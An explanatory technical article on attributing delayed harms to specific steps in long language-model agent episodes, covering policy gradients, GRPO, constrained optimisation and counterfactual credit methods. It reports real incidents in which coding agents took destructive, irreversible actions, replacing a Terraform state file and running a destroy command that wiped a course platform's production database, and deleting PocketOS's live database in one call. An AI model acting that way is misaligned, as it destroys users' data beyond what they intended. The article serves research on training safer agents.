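# Attributing delayed harms to their causal steps in long language-model agent episodes

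## What is a delayed harm, and why does training need to know which step caused it?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on tasks by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, editing settings and sending requests to other programs. A delayed harm is damage that appears one or more steps after the action that caused it, for example when an ordinary process later uses a file or setting the agent changed. Developers often train agents by letting them finish a task, checking the result, and making the behaviour that led to a bad result less likely. When the damage comes late, they can tell from the check that something went wrong, but not which of many earlier actions to discourage.

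### Episodes, steps and an example

An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task, from the instruction to the final check. In each step of an episode, the model reasons in text, takes one action and receives the result. The action is usually a tool call, a structured request that makes an outside program do something, such as run a command with certain arguments. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loop in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. At each step, the agent has an observation containing the user's request, the history so far and the latest tool results. It picks a tool and arguments, and the environment returns the next observation. The loop stops when the agent answers or refuses. During training, the researchers mask out the tool results so that the model is trained only on text it produced.

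*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agent episodes typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up it cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

In an invented 40-step episode, an agent does maintenance on a company's database server. At step 6, with probability 0.2, it changes the data-retention setting, which is the number of days the system keeps old records, from 30 to 0. No records are deleted at that point. At step 34, the agent runs a clean-up script that the user asked for, and the script deletes all records the setting no longer protects. After the last step, a final check gives a penalty of 1 if the customer records are gone.

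If the agent made the edit, harm follows in 90% of continuations, that is, of runs onward from that point. In the other 10% the agent checks the setting before it runs the script. Without the edit, harm still follows in 5% of continuations, by some other route. So in 100 episodes about 20 contain the edit, and 18 of those end in harm; 80 lack it, and 4 of those end in harm. The overall harm rate is

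$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22.$$

Step 34 is the damage step because the records are deleted there. But the user had asked for the script to be run, and the script only applied the existing setting. Step 6 is the better candidate for the causal step, the step at which a different action would have changed the chance of harm, though the answer depends on which alternative action is used for comparison. Training that discouraged the script call would teach the agent to avoid a legitimate request, and it could leave the agent's habit of setting retention periods to zero unchanged.

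### How a final score changes the agent

An agent's policy is the probability it gives each possible action in each state, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning runs the policy, collects a reward and changes $\theta$ to raise the average reward. In the example, the reward is 0 if the records survive and −1 if they do not. A negative reward for an episode that ended in harm is called a safety penalty.

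The standard way to change $\theta$ is the policy gradient. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the probability of a whole episode. That probability is a product: at each step, the chance that the policy picks the action, times the chance that the environment responds with the next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating the sum with respect to $\theta$ removes the environment's terms, because $\theta$ does not affect them. What remains is

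$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, and the gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a score that raises the action's probability if positive and lowers it if negative, in proportion to the score's size.

The update doesn't require knowledge of how the clean-up script works, so the method suits almost any environment. For the same reason, the update can connect a retention setting to a deletion 28 steps later only through $\Psi_t$.

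The simplest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the total reward of the episode. A common refinement counts only the rewards that arrive after the action, since an action cannot affect the past. But when the only reward is −1 at the end, every step still gets −1, including steps 6 and 34. Discounting, which shrinks a reward by a constant factor for each step of delay, gives the steps different values but penalises the wrong step more. With a factor of 0.95, the edit would get about 17% of the penalty and the script call about 74%. Lambert also notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback normally applies no discount to language models.

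A better choice is the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than what the agent does on average in the same state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward once the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected reward before it has picked an action. At step 6 of the example, $V$ is −0.22. The expected reward after the edit is −0.90, so the edit's advantage, $Q - V$, is −0.68. Leaving the setting alone has an advantage of −0.05 + 0.22 = +0.17. An update with these numbers would make the edit much less likely and leaving the setting alone slightly more likely, as desired. But the numbers depend on the rates of 90% and 5%, which are assumed in this invented example. A training run has to estimate those rates, and a single finished episode shows only whether the records survived.

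Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, sidesteps the estimate. It samples a group of $G$ episodes for the same task and scores each against the others. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the advantage of episode $i$, with total reward $R_i$, as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}.$$

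Suppose two episodes in a group of eight end with lost records. The mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each harmful episode gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the other six gets +0.58. GRPO applies an episode's advantage to everything the model wrote in it, so all forty steps of a harmful episode receive −1.73, including both the edit and a routine directory listing. This uniform penalty is wasteful because most of those steps did not contribute to losing the records.

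Rare harm causes two problems for this formula. If all eight episodes end the same way, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal about safety; at a harm rate of 22%, about 14% of groups would contain no harmful episode. If exactly one of the eight is harmful, its advantage grows in size to −2.65, because the standard deviation has shrunk. Some researchers therefore don't divide by the standard deviation, and Zhang writes GRPO's advantage without that division. GRPO also limits how far one batch of episodes can move the probability of an action, but neither this limit nor leaving out the division gives the steps of an episode different advantages.

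### A weighted penalty or a limit on cost

Training must also reward the agent for doing its task, and one way to balance that reward against the safety penalty is to add the two with fixed weights. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores each episode on whether the agent used tools safely, passed them safe arguments, gave a safe final reply, and was helpful. It combines the four scores in a weighted average, makes small adjustments for unfinished or unexplained answers, and trains on the result with GRPO. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while the score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. However, Loye and colleagues capped each conversation at four turns, which leaves little room for delayed harms.

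*SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, objects that a fixed weight sets no boundary, so training can still favor an episode that breaks the safety limit if its task reward is high enough. If finishing the maintenance job added 1 to the score and destroying the records subtracted only 0.5, an episode that did both would score 0.5. A cautious episode that did neither would score 0, so training would favor the first.

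The alternative is to state how much harm is tolerable and let training find the weight. Formally, the policy should

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected task reward, $J_C$ is the expected cost and $d$ is the limit. If an episode costs 1 when the records are gone and 0 otherwise, $J_C$ is simply the harm rate. The usual technique introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and maximises $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$. While the cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and the penalty becomes heavier; once the cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ comes down again and training can concentrate on the task. Girgis and colleagues used a limit of 0.01 for each of two hazards in a small grid-world test. With that limit the maintenance agent, at 0.22, would be far over budget and $\lambda$ would climb.

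They also found that under GRPO, it matters whether reward and cost are combined before or after they are normalised. If they are added first and the sum is divided by its spread, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of everything else. They instead standardise reward and cost separately within the group and then combine them, which gave steadier control of the constraints in their experiments.

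A limit on expected cost applies only to the average over episodes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, states explicitly that such a limit does not guarantee safety in any single episode. For example, an agent that stays within a 1% limit can still destroy the customer records in one job out of a hundred.

Neither method locates the harm within the episode. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a cost advantage, which is positive when an action leads to a higher cost than expected in its state. For the edit at step 6, it is +0.68, which is the earlier figure with its sign reversed and is just as hard to estimate. Agarwal and colleagues object that a single outcome score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that follows a malicious instruction for several steps before aborting. They therefore have a language model compare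 complete episodes in pairs, within groups of four, and reward each episode for the comparisons it wins. This ranks episodes more finely, but GRPO still uses only one reward per episode.

### The credit assignment problem

The maintenance episode ends with a score of −1, and any of its forty actions might have contributed to it. Working out how much each one contributed is the credit assignment problem. The problem is old in reinforcement learning, but long agent episodes make it harder. In Zhang's example, whole-episode scoring gives one wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Separating them requires evidence beyond the final score, whether from other episodes, from rerunning part of this one, or from a model that judges individual steps. Zhang's survey counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 whose main purpose is to assign credit in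 language-model training, and 31 of them deal wholly or partly with agents.

### The loss of a course database

Delayed harms also happen to real systems. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, deleted the live database of his course platform, with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It did so through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file, which is its record of the resources it manages. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, gives this order of events:

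1. He added a new website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart.
2. At about 10 p.m. he began the deployment on a new computer. The state file was still on the old one.
3. Without that file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to create it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but some duplicates already existed.
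4. He told the agent to identify and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it.
5. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
6. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. He let it. By about 11 p.m. the database was gone, together with the network, the load balancers and every snapshot he could see.

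Amazon's support staff found a surviving snapshot on their side and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

The destroy command was the damage step, but its target depended on the state file. It would have destroyed the duplicates if the new file had been in place, but with the old file it targeted the live platform. Unpacking the archive therefore resembles the edit to the retention setting, because it deleted nothing itself but changed what a later command would delete. The cases differ in that the user in the invented example asked for the clean-up script, whereas here the agent itself proposed the destroy command and could have inspected the state file first.

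Accounts of the incident differ on its cause. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traced it to the small setup mistake on the new laptop. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said his mistake came later, when he told the agent about the archive before checking that the clean-up was finished. He had also let the agent act without asking him for permission. Penalizing the agent cannot change these human decisions. For training, the useful candidates are the agent's own actions, unpacking the archive over the current state and running the destroy command without checking what that state contained.

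On 24 April 2026 another coding agent, Cursor, used a single call to the cloud provider Railway to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the episode took nine seconds. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway's interface executed such calls immediately. The action and the damage therefore occurred in the same step, so penalizing that step would have penalized the action that caused the harm.

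## What does it mean for one step to have caused the harm?

When the action and the damage fall in the same step, as in the PocketOS deletion, the step to blame is obvious. In the maintenance episode they are 28 steps apart, and two steps could plausibly be blamed. The records would probably have survived if the agent had left the retention setting alone at step 6. They would also have survived if it had checked the setting at step 34 before running the clean-up script. Choosing between these steps, or dividing the penalty between them, requires a definition of causing harm.

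### Causal credit is a comparison

A claim that an action caused harm is a claim about what would have happened without it. Causal credit puts a number on this. It is the expected result with the action the agent took, minus the expected result with some reference action, when both start from the same state and the same agent carries on afterwards. In notation adapted from Zhang,

$$\Delta(a;\, q, \rho) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a, \rho] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a' \sim q, \rho].$$

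$R$ is the final reward and $a$ is the action taken. The state $z$ is everything just before the step that can affect what follows, including files and settings the agent has not looked at. The distribution $q$ supplies the reference action $a'$, and $\rho$ specifies which policy continues after the step, when the episode stops, how the check scores the episode and how chance enters.

At step 6, an obvious reference is to leave the setting at 30 days. The expected reward is −0.90 with the edit and −0.05 without it, so the edit's causal credit is −0.85. This credit depends on the reference. If the reference were instead to set the period to 1 day, and that lost the records just as often, the edit's credit would be zero.

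Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, point out this ambiguity and resolve it by comparing an action with what would normally have happened, an idea from the literature on causation. For a trained agent, "normally" means the average over its own policy, so the credit is the advantage, which is −0.68 for the edit and +0.17 for leaving the setting alone, as before.

This reference changes as the agent learns. An agent that made the edit 90% of the time would lose the records in 81.5% of episodes. Its edit would have an advantage of only −0.085, even though each edit would be as dangerous as before. Leaving the setting alone would have an advantage of +0.765. A small negative advantage can therefore mean either that a step is only slightly harmful or that it is very harmful but the agent usually takes it.

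The edit's credit also depends on the continuation policy. The records survive 10% of edits because the agent sometimes checks the setting. Measured against leaving the setting alone, the edit's credit would be −0.95 if the agent never checked and roughly zero if it always did. "Step 6 caused the loss" is shorthand for saying that, for an agent that seldom checks, making the edit led to more harm than leaving the setting alone.

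### Three answers to "which step?"

Most research on agent failures attributes each failure to a single step, usually the earliest one at which a correction would have prevented it. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines this step formally. The set $\mathcal{K}$ contains every step $t$ where replacing the action with an ideal one and simulating the rest of the episode again would turn failure into success. The decisive step is the earliest step in $\mathcal{K}$. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, but requires the correction to be feasible and notes that the remaining steps may still contain errors. In the maintenance episode, $\mathcal{K}$ contains steps 6 and 34 if we ignore the 5% risk that remains without the edit, so the decisive step is step 6.

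Taken literally, this rule can select a step that is too early. An ideal agent might have made a backup at step 2, which would also have saved the records. Annotation rules avoid this by looking for an error, rather than any step the agent could have improved. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) selects the earliest step that introduced a decisive error, ignores errors that the agent later repaired, and does not let a missed check replace the step that introduced the error. *SearchAuditor* (2026) explains that later chances of recovery should be ignored because almost every failed run could in principle have been rescued. Both would choose step 6 and treat the missing check as context.

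Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, looks for the latest step instead. The method keeps everything before a step fixed, lets the agent choose again at that step from its unchanged policy, and measures how often harm follows. The "point of commitment" is the last step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference. To apply this to a harmful episode that contains the edit, suppose that the choice between checking and running the script falls at step 34, and that only steps 6 and 34 affect the outcome:

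| Step at which the agent chooses again | Harm rate afterwards | Advantage of the original action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 22% | 0 |
| 6 (the edit) | 22% | −0.68 |
| 7 to 33 | 90% | 0 |
| 34 (the script, without a check) | 90% | −0.10 |
| 35 to 40 | 100% | 0 |

Choosing again at step 2, a directory listing, lowers the harm rate as much as choosing again at step 6, the edit, because the agent gets a fresh chance to leave the setting alone. Since the size of the drop can't distinguish the two steps, Shah looks for the last effect rather than the largest. Here the last effect is at step 34, where one agent in ten would check first. This effect is so small that with ten reruns per step the rule would usually miss it and return step 6. With several hundred, it would return step 34.

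Other researchers ask which step is easiest to repair. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose three small corrections to each step. A step counts as responsible if any of the three turns failure into success, and the method keeps the successful correction that changes the least text. This rule favours step 6, where changing one number is enough, over step 34, where the agent would need a different command. The researchers repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs this way, but re-executed the corrected runs only for Python programs. On the other three benchmarks, a model predicted the outcome.

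Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure repairs by running them. They restore the environment to the state before a step, substitute one action, and let the same agent continue five times. The gain is the resulting success rate minus the rate when the agent's original action is put back at that step. Leaving the setting alone at step 6 would raise survival of the records from 10% to 95%, a gain of 85 points. Checking at step 34 would raise it from 0% to 100%, so step 34 scores higher. These gains are causal credits with the sign reversed and a good action as the reference. The advantage instead uses the agent's average behaviour as the reference, which makes the edit at step 6 look almost seven times worse than the script call at step 34.

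Canale and Soulis accept that their measure doesn't identify a root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can succeed. In their simulated retail back office, making the agent read something it had skipped gained 41 points on average, and redoing the faulty operation gained 46, but these averages come from different sets of failures.

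The choice of rule often changes which step is identified as the cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first faulty state that led to the failure. They compared 88 of these origins with the "decisive" steps that human annotators had marked. The two matched in 40 runs. In 37, the origin was earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption that the agents acted on at the decisive step. In the other 11, the origin was later, mostly because the agents had repaired the error that the annotators marked.

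A developer debugging one run may want any of these answers, depending on whether they want to find where a wrong idea entered or where a safeguard could still have stopped it. Training doesn't require choosing a single step, because the policy gradient uses a score for every action. The advantage provides this score, which is −0.68 for the edit, −0.10 for running the script unchecked and zero for every other action. These scores and the average reward of −0.22 add up to the penalty of −1, so no part of the penalty is counted twice.

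### What a restored state can show and a text log cannot

Zhang's survey gives two formal results on when researchers can estimate causal credit.

The first result, from Zhang, applies when researchers can restore the agent and its environment to the state just before step 6. They force the edit in one branch and the reference action in another, then continue both with the same policy, stopping point, final check and treatment of chance. The average difference in outcome between paired branches is then an unbiased estimate of the causal credit, because the branches differ systematically only in the chosen action. The estimate can still be noisy. A single pair in the example can only give −1, 0 or +1, while 100 independent pairs would estimate the credit of −0.85 with a standard error of about 0.04.

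Restoring the same state is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored snapshots of 24 states in an environment whose tools failed at random. Each snapshot matched its original by checksum, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it made all 24 agree. The final score never differed in their test, and an average over fresh random draws doesn't require identical runs. But the estimate would be biased if a snapshot omitted something that changes the odds of harm, such as a cached copy of the retention setting.

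The result also depends on which part of the state the researchers change. Suppose they restore the maintenance episode at step 20, remove every mention of the edit from the agent's message history, and leave the setting at 0. The comparison then measures how those mentions affect the agent, for instance by prompting it to check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a direct effect of the history. To measure the total effect of the edit, researchers must branch before step 6 or restore both the history and the setting.

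Zhang also shows that a text log alone may not be enough to determine even whether the credit is positive or negative. In his example, a hidden fact $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In practice, $Z$ might be something the agent saw on a dashboard but the log didn't capture. The text before the action is always the same. The agent takes action 1 when $Z = 1$ and action 0 when $Z = 0$, and the reward is always 1.

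From any number of such episodes, an analyst learns only that the agent took each action half the time and always got the reward. The log never contains the result of the action not taken, and two different worlds can fill that gap:

| Hidden fact | Action taken | Reward | Reward for the other action, world 1 | Reward for the other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
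| $Z = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, action 1 would earn 1 in both rows, while action 0 would earn 0 in the first row and 1 in the second, so action 1 is better by one half on average. In world 2, action 0 always earns 1 and action 1 earns it only half the time, so action 1 is worse by one half. Both worlds produce the same log, so no human or model could tell from it which action is better, however large the log or careful the reader.

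Comparing logged episodes can still measure an action's effect if the log records everything that influenced both the action and the result, and if each action has some chance of occurring in each state. In the maintenance example, an analyst could then compare the episodes with the edit to those without it and recover the 90% and 5% figures. The comparison would give the wrong figures if the agent made the edit mainly on servers with nearly full disks, full disks also caused data loss, and the log did not record disk space.

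Zhang therefore ranks reruns from a restored state as the strongest evidence, followed by logged comparisons that meet these conditions, simulated reruns inside a model of the environment, and predictions by critics or judges. Any of these may help training, but a judge's opinion on which step caused the harm remains a prediction until someone compares it with reruns.

### When two steps share the harm

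Comparing one step at a time is misleading when the harm requires two mistakes. Suppose the agent can also switch off the nightly backups at step 12, and the company permanently loses its records only if the agent both does that and makes the edit. In an episode with both mistakes, undoing either one saves the records, so each gets the full blame and the credits add up to −2 for a penalty of 1. If the comparison removes the other mistake first, each one looks harmless. Shah identifies both of these attribution errors and uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps.

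The advantage splits this penalty according to when each mistake happens. If the agent makes each mistake with probability 0.2, the chance of harm is 4% at the start, 20% after the edit and 100% once the backups are off. The edit therefore has an advantage of −0.16, and switching off the backups has an advantage of −0.80.

The opposite difficulty arises when either mistake would have been enough to cause the harm. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) repeats the standard example, found in Joseph Halpern's book *Actual Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by a simple comparison neither throw made a difference.

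An agent could do the same by setting the retention period to 0 and later passing the script an option to delete everything. Correcting just one of these mistakes would not save the records. The set $\mathcal{K}$ is then empty, so Xia and colleagues' rule does not identify a decisive step. Theories of actual causation get around this by holding some facts fixed during the comparison. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, Suzy's throw does make the difference. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies these theories to sequences of decisions by several agents.

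With the same probabilities of 0.2, the chance of harm is now 36% at the start and 100% after the first mistake. The first mistake gets −0.64 and the second gets 0, so training on this episode alone would not discourage the second. But in other episodes the agent makes only the second mistake, which then gets the penalty. Averaged over many episodes, the policy gradient discourages the two mistakes equally, both here and in the backup example.

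Failed runs with more than one independent fault are common enough to matter. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault in 34 of the 95 failed runs they analysed. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, and for 5 of those failures no model found an action that repaired the run by itself. They suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

### When the cause lies outside the agent

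Some harm comes from the environment. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the environment as a second, imaginary player called nature, and give its moves advantages of their own. Without discounting, the total reward of an episode is then

$$R = V(s_0) + \sum_t A_t + \sum_t B_t,$$

where $V(s_0)$ is the average reward, $A_t$ is the advantage of the agent's action at step $t$, and $B_t$ is the amount by which the environment's response raised or lowered the expected reward. They call the two sums skill and luck.

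Suppose that the 5% of harm without the edit comes from disk failures. In an episode where the agent leaves the setting alone and the disk then fails, the penalty splits into

$$-1 = -0.22 + 0.17 - 0.95.$$

The agent's decision at step 6 keeps its positive advantage of 0.17 even though the episode ended in harm, because the −0.95 is attributed to the disk. A uniform penalty would have discouraged that decision. Separating skill from luck also requires care about what counts as luck. In the harmful episode with the edit, the final −0.10 counts as skill because it came from the agent's failure to check. If the 10% of escapes had instead depended on whether a backup existed, the same −0.10 would have been luck.

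*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses this distinction to test credit methods. In a 100-step task, the first action selects one of two branches. On one branch, a coin toss decides the reward at step 2, so the later actions have no effect. A correct method must give those actions zero credit and credit the first action only for selecting the branch.

Annotation schemes that always name an agent can misidentify the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs in Who&When, a well-known set of labelled failures, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, and in 21 of those 25 the labels attribute the failure to one of the other agents. Training on such labels would penalise an agent for a crash outside its control.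 *LongRCA Bench* allows a failure to be attributed to the input, but only if the task instruction and the test explicitly contradict each other.

An outside cause doesn't always clear the agent of responsibility. If a user mistakenly asks for a retention period of 0, the agent could ask for confirmation. Carrying out the request has negative causal credit compared with asking, even though the mistake was the user's.

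### When the agent acted reasonably

Now suppose that, according to the server's documentation, the retention setting affects only temporary log files. The agent sets it to 0 to free disk space, but the documentation is wrong and the customer records disappear. The edit is as much a cause as before, with a credit of −0.85 relative to leaving the setting alone. But whether the agent is at fault depends on what it knew or could have found out.

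Several labelling schemes combine identifying the step that caused a failure with judging whether the agent could have avoided it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives priority to the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly and failed to, and *DeFA* (2026) checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. Wang and colleagues record where each fault began separately from what kind of fault it was. Of their 95 failures, 40 began with a wrong decision despite adequate information, and only 4 began with a brief containing a flaw the agent could not have known about. They describe these categories as the hardest part of the labelling, and none of their runs damaged an outside system, so the proportions may not carry over to delayed harms.

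The case against singling out the reasonable edit for a penalty in training is that an agent can adapt its behaviour only to what it observes. Suppose the documentation is wrong on one server in 100, and freeing the disk space earns a reward of 0.05. On average the edit then gains 0.05 and loses 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085, so the agent should keep making it when its only alternative is to leave the setting alone. Training on all 100 servers would preserve the habit, because the 99 small gains outweigh the one large penalty. A method that collected only the harmful episodes and penalised the causal step in each would include only the server with the wrong documentation, and would teach the agent to avoid an action that is usually right.

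Restoring the state does not remove this problem. It gives the correct credit for a server with faulty documentation, but the agent couldn't tell that it was on one. Pan and colleagues raise a related caveat about interpreting the advantage as a causal effect. Their argument assumes that the agent observes the whole state, and they expect partly hidden states to need more elaborate methods.

The answer changes if the agent could easily have found out that the documentation was wrong. Suppose it could list the files that the script would delete. On the one server in 100 with faulty documentation, this check would avoid the loss of 0.85 but forgo the gain of 0.05, so on average it is worth 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 of reward. If the effort of checking reduces reward by less than that, the agent does better to check before every such edit, even with no particular reason to doubt the documentation.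 A penalty then helps by making checking more likely. If no check worth running could have revealed the error, an extra penalty would only make the agent more reluctant to change settings, and the better remedy is to correct the documentation.

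## What is lost when every step shares the penalty?

In a harmful episode that contains the edit, the step-level advantages are −0.68 for the edit at step 6, −0.10 for running the script unchecked at step 34, and zero for the other 38 steps. GRPO instead gives all 40 steps the same advantage, computed from the ending. *PBSD* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a weak and noisy way to judge single steps, because the steps of a long search episode contribute very unequally to the answer.

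### One group of eight episodes

In the earlier group of eight episodes, two lose the records. Every step of those two gets −1.73, and every step of the six safe episodes gets +0.58. To put the step-level advantages on the same scale, we divide them by the group's standard deviation of 0.43. The edit should then get −1.57 and the script call −0.23, so the uniform penalty is about right for the edit but more than seven times too large for the script call. The other 38 steps should get zero. Some of them may be good habits, such as reading the documentation before touching a file, and the update makes the agent less likely to repeat them.

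The safe episodes contain the opposite mistake. If every group had two harmful episodes, step 6 would get these scores:

| Choice at step 6 | Ending | Episodes in 100 | Score for step 6 | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Records lost | 18 | −1.73 | Discourages the edit |
| Edit | Records survive | 2 | +0.58 | Encourages the edit |
| No edit | Records lost | 4 | −1.73 | Discourages leaving the setting alone |
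| No edit | Records survive | 76 | +0.58 | Encourages leaving the setting alone |

In 6 episodes out of 100, the update pushes the choice at step 6 in the wrong direction. In two of those 6, the agent made the edit and then saved the records by checking the setting at step 34. Both the edit and the check get +0.58, even though the edit made the check necessary.

Researchers who train agents on ordinary tasks describe the same mixture. In an example from *T2SPO* (2026), a shopping agent makes a redundant search and then buys the right product, and GRPO reinforces both actions. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) plots vector representations of steps from failed and successful episodes early in training. Many steps from failed episodes fall among those from successful ones but still receive a negative advantage.

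### Right on average, but noisy

These errors cancel if training sees enough episodes. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an episode's score is its reward minus the average reward, which is −0.22 in the long run. A harmful episode therefore scores −0.78 and a safe one +0.22. The average score for the edit is

$$0.9 \times (-0.78) + 0.1 \times 0.22 = -0.68,$$

and for leaving the setting alone it is

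$$0.05 \times (-0.78) + 0.95 \times 0.22 = +0.17.$$

These are exactly the step-level advantages. (In a real group, the average includes the episode itself, which shrinks both numbers by one-eighth but does not change their signs.) The same sum for an action that makes no difference, such as a directory listing, is 0.22 × (−0.78) + 0.78 × 0.22 = 0. So the uniform penalty discourages the edit and, on average, has no effect on the directory listing.

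The update from a single group can be far from the average. Suppose the agent lists a directory in a short form or a long form, equally often, and the choice has no effect on the records. In a group with two harmful episodes, the scores of the episodes that used the long form usually do not add up to zero, so in 84% of such groups the update favours one form by chance. Later groups tend to undo the change, but every routine step produces random changes of this kind, and together they can obscure the push against the edit.

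In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call this effect signal dilution and work out how fast it grows. They call a state routine if the final reward has the same distribution whichever action the agent takes there. All other states are critical. For a coding agent, choosing which file to patch is usually critical. Choosing whether to run the whole test suite or only the failing tests is usually routine, once the agent has decided to look at the failing tests. Decision density, written $\rho$, is the average number of critical states in an episode divided by the number of steps.

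In the maintenance episode, step 6 is always critical. Step 34 is critical only in the 20% of episodes with the edit, because a check changes nothing without the edit. Episodes average 1.2 critical states in 40 steps, so the decision density is 0.03.

The argument starts by splitting the update for one episode into two parts. Write $A$ for the episode's advantage and $u_t$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction that makes the action at step $t$ more likely. Then

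$$g = A \sum_{\text{critical } t} u_t + A \sum_{\text{routine } t} u_t.$$

In a routine state, the average of $A$ is the same number $m$ after every action the agent might take. The average contribution of that state is therefore

$$m \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = m\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0,$$

since the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. The whole signal comes from the critical steps, with uniform credit as much as with step-level credit.

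A routine step contributes nothing to the update in any episode when step-level advantages are exact, because its advantage is zero. With uniform credit, it contributes $A u_t$, which averages to zero but varies from episode to episode. These contributions accumulate, so the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of routine steps.

Pernot and Retault measure the damage by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation. Imagine adding routine steps to an episode while the important decisions stay the same. The average update keeps roughly its size under both methods. The variance stays roughly constant with step-level credit and grows with the episode's length $T$ under uniform credit. Hence

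$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{step}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{uniform}}} \propto \sqrt{T} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

If the maintenance job took 160 steps instead of 40 and the added steps were all routine, the advantage of step-level credit would double. But a long episode in which most steps matter would not have this problem. Pernot and Retault conclude that decision density, rather than length, determines how much is lost with uniform credit.

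The proof gives a best case for step-level credit, because it makes assumptions that real training can break. It assumes that the agent keeps varying its routine actions. If the agent always lists directories the same way, those steps add little noise and the gap shrinks. Real steps are also seldom perfectly routine, and exact advantages are not available.

### A controlled test, and what an imperfect critic does to the gap

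Pernot and Retault tested the prediction in a small game called Diluted Doors. The agent makes four choices that matter, each between four doors, only one of which is correct. Each choice is followed by 0 to 50 routine steps at which every path leads to an equivalent place. The reward comes at the end and equals the fraction of the four choices that were correct. The agent was a transformer with 30,000 parameters. Pernot and Retault calculated exact advantages for the step-level method when they measured the untrained agent's signal-to-noise ratio.

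| Decision density | Signal-to-noise gap in favour of step-level credit | Updates to reach 90% of the maximum reward, uniform credit | Same, step-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|
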